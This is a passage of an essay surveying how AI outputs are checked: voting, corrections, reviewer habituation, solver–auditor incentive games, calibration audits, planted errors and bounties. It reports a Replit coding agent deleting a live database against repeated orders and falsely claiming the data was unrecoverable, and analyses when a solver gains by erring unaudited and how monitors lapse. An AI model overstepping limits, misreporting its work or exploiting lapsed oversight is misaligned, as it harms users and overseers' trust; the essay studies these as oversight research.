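On hard questions, voting among a model's repeated answers often makes a right answer less likely. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), two small models answered each of 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times. Voting was less likely to give the right answer than a single attempt on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because the gains on the other questions were larger. Even on the questions where its attempts agreed most, Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time.

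*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tests how well models check mathematical working. Voting cut one of GPT-OSS 20B's scores from 76.3 to 32 percent, apparently because the model kept applying a wrong rule. Voting was more useful with a model that had first been trained for the task.

Taking a vote among a model's answers from repeated runs does almost nothing when those answers hardly vary. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to predict how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99 percent of voters. For the group it represented worst, using five runs was no more accurate than using one.

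A team can find out whether voting is likely to help by running a model only twice on each of a set of yes-or-no questions with known answers. The two models described earlier are both right 80 percent of the time, but the one with only random errors will be right in both runs on 64 percent of the questions (0.8 × 0.8), compared with 80 percent for the one with only systematic errors. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows how to use the average accuracy and the share of questions answered correctly twice to calculate upper and lower bounds on the accuracy that any given number of votes can achieve.

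The right answer often loses the vote. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, had models plan disaster responses by combining 26 software tools. Depending on the model and method, voting failed to select a correct plan that the model had produced on 10 to 19 percent of tasks. With one method, voting among GPT-4o-mini's plans stopped improving after eight attempts, when it selected a correct plan for 131 of 183 tasks, although the model had produced a correct plan for 153 after 32 attempts. Votes among different models can also fail to select the right answer. At least one of the 15 models that Manrique and colleagues tested was right on 98.4 percent of the Colombian law questions, but their joint vote was right on 84.3 percent.

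An external check that accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones could recover these answers, however rarely they turn up. An answer that turns up in one run out of ten has a 90 percent chance of appearing at least once in 22 runs. But a poor check can make the results worse. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues replaced the vote with a model that had read the tools' specifications, that model fixed 90 wrong choices but overturned 175 right ones. If the right answer never turns up, more runs won't help, and the model producing the answers needs new information or training.

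### Where a correction can live

GPT-4.1 mini was no better at the puzzle after making a million moves without an error. In a second run, the model would receive the same text at step 10,241 with the same weights, and the votes would probably split in much the same way. A correction that would prevent this could go in several places.

OpenAI could put the correction in the next version's weights by training the model on lists until it reads them reliably. This is the only option that changes what produces the error, and it might also help with lists in spreadsheets or invoices. However, it has the side effects described earlier, and the old version will still misread lists wherever people use it. It is debatable whether OpenAI would have corrected the model or replaced it with a better one.

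The people running the puzzle could instead add a sentence to every call saying that the last number in each list is the top disk, which the original instructions showed only through an example. This might solve the problem completely, but the weights would be the same, and the error would return if someone deleted the sentence. Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, makes this objection to the memory features of commercial chatbots, comparing them to someone who has to reread a diary every few seconds.

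The correction could also be a rule in the surrounding software that rejects any move placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The model would still misread the list, but the software would discard the illegal move and prompt the model again. Natangelo objects that blocking an output isn't the same as recognizing an error. The rule would also allow a move that was legal but wrong, such as moving the smallest disk counterclockwise.

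Which of these three changes correct "the system" depends on what the term includes. If it means only the model, only new weights correct it. All three changes count as corrections if the system is everything between the question and the released answer, including the instructions and the rules. Natangelo uses the narrower meaning and would say that the last two changes only improve the model's surroundings.

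This makes no difference to whether the puzzle is correct. The rule may even be the safest choice, because it works no matter how badly the model reads. It also stays in place if the company switches to another model, whereas a correction in the weights is lost.

The difference matters when an error is one instance of a wider problem. Natangelo gives an invented example of an assistant whose notes record that the user has favism, an inherited condition in which certain drugs can destroy red blood cells. When the user reports pain when urinating, the assistant suggests aspirin. The user objects, and the assistant suggests nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic with a similar warning. The objection removed one bad suggestion but not its cause. A rule that compared every suggested drug with a list would have blocked both, provided somebody had compiled the list and the software had a record of the condition.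 A model that had learned to check for such conflicts might also catch one that nobody had listed.

Corrections made outside the model are only as general as the people who write them make them, and they apply only where those people put them. If one company writes a rule to correct a misreading, another company that uses the same model still gets the misreading, because it doesn't have the rule.

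### Who can be held to their word

None of this gives the model a stake in being right. Deb Roy, who studies communication at MIT, argues in *Words Without Consequence* (2026) that accountability requires a lasting agent whom others can hold to its word. On this view, a system without memory can't be accountable, even if it can be accurate, because whatever made a claim is no longer there when the claim turns out to be wrong.

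Apologies are a good test of this argument. In October 2024, someone opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by writing that an answer it had given the other day was wrong and had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" and asked what the topic had been. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that such a reply counts for about as much as a bank's recorded apology for the wait. In a full apology, a person acknowledges what happened, accepts blame and commits to not doing it again, but Copilot had to ask what had happened. Chatbots also tend to apologize whenever a user complains, even if the complaint is unjustified.

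Magnus and colleagues explain why this problem is worse for apologies than for statements of fact. A reader can check a chatbot's factual claim without believing that anyone meant it. "The lamps would save 48,000 kilowatt-hours" is true or false whoever wrote it. But "I won't make this mistake again" is a promise about the speaker, and a reader can rely on it only as far as the speaker is able to keep it.

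Only the part of their case that rests on forgetting gets weaker as more chatbots keep notes between sessions. They also hold that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, which some philosophers dispute, and that even if a chatbot did better after apologizing, this would not show that it had decided to improve. They allow that a future chatbot might credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors. Such a signal would be useful to anyone relying on the chatbot, even if it was not a real apology.

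According to Natangelo, a lasting AI agent would have to retain what matters, keep its goals under pressure, make its corrections last, hold consistent positions and stay within its role, all at once and over time. A memoryless model is the same at every call, but Natangelo does not count this as continuity, because the model's earlier commitments don't constrain what it does later. The proposal has no scoring method and reports no tests of any system. Natangelo thinks it unlikely that a memoryless system could meet these requirements, but leaves the possibility open and accepts that some tools, such as calculators, don't need continuity.

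Even if a system has no memory, people can hold responsible the company that built it or the one that put it to use. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares after his grandmother's death. It told him to book immediately and claim the bereavement discount afterward, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. As Natangelo recounts, a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay 812 Canadian dollars. The chatbot did not need to remember Moffatt, because the airline still existed, had money to pay, and could change what its website told people.

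Another of Natangelo's cases supports the reply. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes, although the user had told it eleven times in capital letters not to touch the database. The agent admitted to a "catastrophic failure" but wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologized publicly and, unlike the agent, could have the product changed. Natangelo reads the deletion as a failure of continuity, but after so many repetitions, the agent may have ignored the instruction without forgetting it.

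Holding companies responsible is also difficult, because the business that deploys a model can rewrite its instructions and add rules but usually can't change the weights. The developer can change them but may never hear about the error. A court can decide which of them should pay, but its answer may depend on whether the error was a false statement about a refund policy, which the business could have checked, or a systematic error that affects every customer of the same model. Liability also usually begins when somebody notices the harm and complains, as Moffatt did, so if no one reads the output, a company that is fully responsible in principle may never be held to account.

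We also don't know whether a lasting AI agent would make fewer errors. Natangelo argues that it would be more reliable over long interactions, but nobody has built one that meets all five conditions and compared it with a memoryless model that has good checks. A lasting agent could carry its mistakes forward along with its commitments, which is what von Neumann feared in machines that use their own output as input. It is also unclear what would count as a consequence for such an agent. A developer can retrain a model after an error, and the next version may do better, but it is unclear whether that version is the same agent, having learned from the error, or a different agent that replaced it.

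## Who does the checking, and what keeps them at it?

Every remedy described so far seems to need someone or something to examine an output and act on what it finds. A critic's list of faults changes nothing if no program or person uses it, and a forecaster's bad score does no good if people trust their next forecast just as much. If so, a company that removes its human readers needs another checker and a reason to expect that it will keep checking.

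Engagement can fail at either step. Grokipedia's readers kept examining articles for months after everyone had stopped acting on their suggestions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) draws a related distinction between an advisory review and an effective gate. An advisory review can record a rejection without preventing the software from carrying out the action, whereas a rejection at an effective gate changes what the software does next. The opposite failure is a reviewer who can stop an output but approves it without looking. This is harder to notice because the log shows the same approval as if the reviewer had read every line.

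### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

On many software projects, a person must review each code change before it takes effect, including changes proposed by AI agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-proposed changes in the first seven months of 2025, covering 11,429 reviews. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth. Over the same span, the rate of formal requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

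The reviewers may have been responding to better code. The agents received updates during those months, and the study did not directly measure code quality. Yu and colleagues point out that the proposals did not get smaller, and that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But if the agents had improved, the pattern would be the same, since their code would win more approvals and human code would not. Better code would also attract fewer comments.

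*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, gives another reason for caution. It found that reviewers' comments were about as long, varied and specific at the end as at the beginning. Reviewers who still commented seem to have still been reading, but the comments can't show how closely anyone read the code they approved without commenting.

Planting a known error makes it possible to test a checker without having to judge code quality. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. During the session, the text of one request was changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, while an automatic classifier, a model that judges whether commands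 are safe, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more requests, but the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a deleted file would not have mattered to them, and those who reached fifty requests may have been the quickest to click. Still, users approve 97 percent of such requests in ordinary work, so approving them can become a habit.

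People who are careful in one kind of review aren't necessarily careful in another. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but it gives little reason to think that warning developers would stop them from doing it.

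Even attentive people miss errors more often when errors are rare. The introduction to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. The effect extends to experts. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* reports that clinicians missed cancers in a set of mammograms where 1 percent of cases were positive, although they found the same cancers when half were. A person who reviews a good model's work is in much the same position as these clinicians, because most of what they check has nothing wrong with it.

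### Why a harsher penalty can leave the error rate unchanged

A checker may also stop because it expects to lose more by checking than it gains. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this as a game between two models, a solver and an auditor, using ideas from the economics of crime and policing. The solver gives an answer, and the auditor decides whether to send it for a thorough examination. The solver gains from a wrong answer that goes undetected, because training may have rewarded a plausible guess more than an admission of ignorance. If an audit exposes the error, the solver incurs a penalty. The auditor earns a reward for catching an error, but it incurs a penalty for each audit and a further penalty if the answer turns out to be right.

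Let *c* be the auditor's reward for a catch, *a* the cost of an audit, and *f* the extra cost of a false alarm. Let *g* be the solver's gain from erring, and *d* the gap between its reward for an answer that passes and its penalty for one that fails an audit. The game has an equilibrium, a pair of behaviors that neither side can improve on alone, at

share of answers that are right = (c − a) / (c + f),

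share of answers audited = g / d.

Suppose the auditor gains 10 points for catching an error, loses 1 for each audit and loses 2 more for a false alarm. The solver gains 2 points from erring, earns 4 for an answer that passes and loses 6 if caught, so *d* is 10. At equilibrium, 9/12 (75 percent) of answers are right, and the auditor examines 2/10 (20 percent) of all answers.

If the penalty rises from 6 points to 16, the gap *d* becomes 20, so the auditor examines only 10 percent of answers. Of all answers, 75 percent are still right, but the share that are wrong and unaudited rises from 20 percent (0.25 × 0.8) to 22.5 percent (0.25 × 0.9).

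The reason is that the auditor's costs and rewards determine how many errors the solver makes. When a quarter of answers are wrong, an audit earns on average

0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 2 − 1 = 0,

so the auditor has no preference between auditing and not auditing. If a harsher penalty pushed errors below a quarter, audits would lose money, the auditor would stop, and the solver could err safely again. Changing the auditor's side of the bargain works better. Halving the cost of an audit raises the share of right answers to 79 percent, and doubling the reward for a catch raises it to 86 percent.

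In practice, the two sides may never settle at this equilibrium. If the solver is always right, the auditor gains by stopping. The solver then gains by erring, which makes auditing worthwhile again, and the renewed auditing makes honesty worthwhile again. Agarwal and colleagues show that models that adjust gradually in training do not generally converge to the equilibrium, and therefore propose changing the rewards as training proceeds.

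One experiment used a small coding model as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor wrote one test meant to expose a bug or declined to object. After each of 80 rounds, software measured how well the pair did on problems with known tests and chose one of eight sets of rewards for the next round. With rewards chosen this way, wrong programs fell from 61.9 to 28.6 percent of all responses, while in the two versions with fixed rewards they ended at about 60 percent.

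Part of the improvement came from caution. On a separate set of programming problems, the model trained with changing rewards gave wrong programs 57 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the one trained with fixed rewards, but it also declined to answer much more often and solved fewer problems. It scored below the untrained model on the researchers' own scale of good and bad outcomes. Each method had only one training run, and the experiment relied on tests that people had written to check which programs were right.

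The game covers only errors that the solver could avoid by trying harder or declining to answer. When a model gives a false answer with high confidence, it gains nothing from the error and can't respond to the penalty. For systematic errors like this, only the part of the game about keeping the auditor at work is useful.

Adding auditors doesn't necessarily help, because each may leave the work to the others. Blockchains, which are public ledgers kept by many competing computers, ran into this problem early. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes how the computers that maintained the Ethereum ledger raced to add new entries and were supposed to check one another's entries without pay. A computer that did a long check fell behind in the race, but one that skipped it risked building on an entry that the rest would reject. Teutsch and Reitwießner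 blame this "verifier's dilemma" for a July 2015 incident in which Bitcoin's ledger split into conflicting versions.

### The better the system, the bigger the audit

Rare errors are hard to catch for statistical reasons as well as human ones. If a system makes one error in a thousand outputs and an auditor checks a random hundred, the chance of finding nothing wrong is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. For a system that makes one error in ten thousand, the chance is about 99 percent, so a clean audit is only weak evidence of which error rate a system has.

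Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, works out what this means for an audit of how well calibrated a model's confidence is. The first result is a threshold. If the number of checked outputs times the error rate is well below 1, the auditor will probably see no errors, and no method can reliably detect even a calibration gap as large as the error rate itself. Above the threshold, the smallest gap that an ordinary audit can measure is roughly

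(L × error rate / outputs checked)^(1/3),

where L limits how abruptly the gap can change from one confidence level to the next.

With L = 1 and 10,000 checked outputs, the limit for a model that is wrong 8 percent of the time is about 2 percentage points, a quarter of its error rate. For a better model that is wrong 1 percent of the time, the limit falls to 1 point, but that is as large as its error rate. To measure the gap to within a quarter of the new error rate, the auditor would need 640,000 checked outputs, 64 times as many as before.

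An auditor can do much better by choosing which confidence levels to sample as results come in. The limit then becomes the square root of the error rate divided by the number of outputs checked, or about 0.1 points for the better model in the example. Someone still has to check whether each sampled answer is right.

Wang also proves that without known right answers, no evaluation can guarantee a good estimate of calibration, however capable the judging model is. The proof compares two situations in which a model gives the same answers with the same confidence, but the confidence is justified in only one. A judge that sees only the questions and answers can't tell the two situations apart. Wang concludes that self-evaluation provides "zero information", which is an overstatement outside the worst case. A judge that can do arithmetic, for example, can work out the right answer to an arithmetic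 question from the question alone. But the proof does show that anyone who relies on such a judge is assuming it can recognize right answers, and that further judging by the same model can't test this assumption.

The problem gets worse with more steps if the auditor sees only the final result. When L is 2, Wang's bound implies that a ten-step process could need about a thousand times as many checked outputs as a single step. This is a good reason to check each step separately, as the software did in the million-move puzzle.

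### Random audits

A random audit checks an unpredictable sample of outputs, mainly to estimate how many errors remain and to discourage cheating. It catches few errors directly. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong and the auditor samples 200, the audit will find about two. The estimate will also be rough, since two errors in 200 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 0.1 to 3.6 percent.

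How likely an audit must be to catch cheating in order to discourage it depends on the stakes. If a cheat gains V when undetected and loses L when caught, cheating loses on average when the chance of detection is above V/(V + L). That threshold is one in three for a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, and two in three for a gain of 2 and a loss of 1.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tested random audits between two AI agents, a trader that proposed deals and a risk manager that approved or rejected them. The trader attached up to four claims to each proposal, for example that its risk was within the limit. When the manager audited 30 percent of proposals, checking one randomly chosen claim did about as well as checking all four. Bad deals made up 0.6 percent of approvals with one check and 1 percent with four.

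Bańka and Chudziak credit the threat of an audit, but their other results make this doubtful. In one version, misreporting gained the trader 2 if it went undetected and lost it 1 if caught, so it was profitable unless the manager caught it at least two-thirds of the time. The manager audited only 30 percent of the time, yet only 0.4 percent of approvals were bad. In the main experiment, bad approvals stayed below 1 percent even without audits. The trader apparently misreported little whether or not it was audited, perhaps because its underlying model, GPT-4.1, has little tendency to. The audits were also perfectly accurate, which real audits rarely are.

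A deployed model with fixed weights can't respond to a higher risk of being audited unless its instructions mention the change. Otherwise, it will behave the same whether software audits 1 percent of its outputs or 50 percent. The audit results can still affect the model's next round of training, or the company that would have to pay for the errors.

### Errors planted to test the checker

Airports routinely test whether their baggage screeners are paying attention. Many countries require threat image projection, in which software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the system reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain. The inserted images have to look real for the method to work, but Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image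 Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that they sometimes don't.

Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real ones a checker misses. Suppose a reviewer finds 45 of 50 planted errors and 90 real ones. If the two kinds are equally hard to find, the reviewer catches about 90 percent of both, so the text had about 100 real errors and about 10 remain. If the planted errors are easier to find, as many of Tsui's were, the estimate of remaining errors is too low.

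Planting targets may also help people find real ones. In experiments reported in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10 percent of the displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 displays that always contained a T, and told students afterward where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any change in false alarms.

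The benefit was narrow, however. When students had to look for either a T or an O, they improved most on whichever letter the planted displays contained more often. Eye tracking showed that they were drawn more strongly to shapes like the planted ones but didn't inspect more of each display. If this carries over to reviewing text, planting arithmetic errors in a model's reports would help reviewers find arithmetic errors but do little to help them find invented court cases.

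Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared two readers per image with a single reader who also saw many planted targets, at equal workload. In the more realistic experiment, the planted targets raised both hits and false alarms, and readers seemed no better at telling tumors from harmless spots. The study was small and used simulated images, but Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

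Planted errors can show whether an AI critic has stopped working or got worse, for instance after a company replaces the underlying model. They can't restore its attention, because it doesn't get bored. The same test is useful for an automatic gate. Software could send the gate one known bad output an hour and halt all releases if the gate passes it. The software must keep track of what it planted, or the tests will add errors to the released outputs.

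### Bounties and bonds

Even paying checkers, which seems the simplest way to keep them at work, can fail. Teutsch and Reitwießner considered several ways to pay them for Truebit, a system that lets anyone pay strangers to run long calculations for use on Ethereum. A fee for checking attracts people who collect the money without looking, and a larger fee attracts more of them. A bounty for finding errors rewards real work, but it covers the cost of checking only if errors are common enough. If a check costs $1 and finding an error earns $100, checking is profitable only while more than one answer in a hundred is wrong. If one in a thousand is wrong, a checker earns an average of ten cents per dollar spent and stops checking.

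Truebit combines a bounty with planted errors. The solver prepares a right answer and a wrong one, and in about one in every thousand tasks, chosen at random, the solver must publish the wrong one. A checker who reports it wins a jackpot. Since nobody can tell in advance which tasks have a forced error, a checker who wants the jackpot has to check them all. If a check costs $1, the jackpot must be at least $1,000 for the checker to break even, and more if several checkers may have to share it.

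Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that Truebit would need to charge an extra 500 to 5,000 percent of the cost of each task to pay for the checking. A solver could also try to win the jackpot fraudulently by submitting a wrong answer and reporting it under another identity, so both solvers and checkers have to put down deposits larger than the expected jackpot. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes replacing the jackpot with several solvers who must each submit an answer. None of them can skip the work, because a random answer would differ from the others. This works for calculations, but language models that share a misconception would submit the same wrong answer, and no dispute would begin.

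Bounties may also have a limited effect on human attention. In the search experiments of *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards made people faster and more accurate at finding rare targets, but how often a target appeared influenced them more than the size of its reward.

With a bond, the party making a claim deposits money and loses it if anyone successfully challenges the claim within a fixed period. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe their company's system for applying this to language models. An operator makes a deposit, runs a model, and publishes an encrypted record of the request and the answer. If someone challenges the answer, a committee reruns the request and compares the results byte by byte. The system has to fix the hardware, the software and the random choices so that an honest rerun will match.

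A match shows that the operator ran the promised model on the promised request, but not that the answer is true. If Grok had written Savage's entry under this system, a rerun would have reproduced the invented articles exactly, and the operator would have kept its deposit. To make the deposit depend on whether the answer is true, the parties have to agree on evidence that can settle the claim, such as readings from the electricity meters in the warehouse.

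A bond penalizes the party in the wrong only after a successful challenge, so someone also has to make the challenge. If operators never cheat, watchers earn nothing and may leave, which would make cheating safe.

### Which remedies need a person while they run?

We can more easily judge the claim that every remedy needs engagement if we separate examining from acting and ask when people have to take part.

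| Remedy | What examines the output, and when | What acts on the result | Is a person needed at run time? | What people do beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The checker, before release | Software that rejects invalid proofs | No | Write and read the specification |
| Automatic gate | Tests and rules, before release | Software that holds or discards the output | Only if someone is to rescue good outputs that it holds | Choose the rules and the sources to trust |
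| AI critic | Another model, before release | The first model or a voting rule | Not for each output, but someone must measure its misses from time to time | Decide how many false alarms to accept |
| Log of claims | An event or a meter, after release | A training loop or a suspension rule | Not if events settle the claims | Choose the questions and the consequences |
| Stored correction | A test or a person when the system stores it | A later session that retrieves and applies it | Only where no test can supply or confirm the correction | Build the tests and set where corrections apply |

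A person does not have to read each output. Nobody read the 180 million lines of proof that Claude wrote for the software libraries, and nobody needed to, because Rocq had checked them. Nobody reviewed the million moves of the disk puzzle as the system made them, either.

The claim is closer to the truth if a program can do the engaging, but an output can still be correct when nothing has engaged with it. If a developer trains a model's next version to stop misreading lists, that version's answers may be right even if nothing examines them. Stored corrections work in a similar way, since one examination can improve many later outputs. In both cases, the improvement started with someone or something examining an earlier output.

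Work that people do beforehand goes out of date. A gate that enforces a three-year payback will keep enforcing it after the warehouse's owner decides to sell the building. Wang calculates how long a calibration audit remains valid by dividing the largest acceptable error by the rate at which calibration drifts. If a company can tolerate an error of 2 percentage points and the error grows by half a point a month, it has to repeat the audit after four months. Somebody also has to measure the drift rate.

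Automatic checks can also make human review more effective. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and an automatic gate holds back 80 of the wrong ones and 1 percent of the right ones. A person who reviews the 179 held outputs will find that about 45 percent are wrong, compared with 1 percent of all outputs, and the search experiments suggest that this person will miss a smaller share of the errors. The other 20 errors are among the 9,821 outputs that the gate released, where only a random audit is likely to find any. If the company has nobody to read the held outputs, the software can discard them all, including the 99 good ones.

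### Where the chain of checkers can stop

In practice, a chain of checkers, each checking the one before it, can stop at a check so simple that people have no serious reason to doubt it. Otherwise, every checker that can fail would seem to need another checker, without end.

Truebit uses a procedure called the verification game to settle disputes over calculations that are far too long for Ethereum's computers to repeat. Suppose a solver and a challenger disagree about a calculation of a billion steps. The solver publishes hashes of the machine's state at several points along the way. The challenger identifies the first hash that differs from its own, and the two repeat the procedure on the steps between that hash and the one before it. If each round halves the number of steps in dispute, thirty rounds reduce the disagreement to a single step, since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. Ethereum's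 computers then carry out that step and declare a winner.

The network that settles the dispute can be far less powerful than either party. But the game works only if the task breaks into steps with definite results, the challenger has done the whole calculation, and the network carries out the last step correctly. A proof checker similarly reduces a long argument to small steps, and its users have to trust the program that checks those steps. In both cases, people can scrutinize one small mechanism closely and then use it many times.

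Planting errors is another way to stop the chain. Whoever planted an error already knows where it is, so testing a reviewer doesn't require a better reviewer. A clerk who could never find a subtle mistake in a contract can still change a date and see whether the reviewer notices. But the test covers only mistakes that someone knows how to make. If everyone involved believes something false, nobody will think to plant it as an error.

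A measurement can end the chain of checks even though instruments also fail. An electricity meter may run slow, but not because a language model overestimated the savings. The meter's mistakes have a different cause from the model's, so a reading that contradicts the report is good evidence that something is wrong. The owner can test the meter against another one without understanding how the report was written.

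The last person to check a recommendation is usually someone who stands to lose if it is wrong. The warehouse owner pays for the lamps and the electricity and so, unlike an auditor, has a reason to examine the report without being paid to. This is weaker protection than it seems, because the Claude Code users who approve 97 percent of requests are presumably also working mostly on projects that matter to them.
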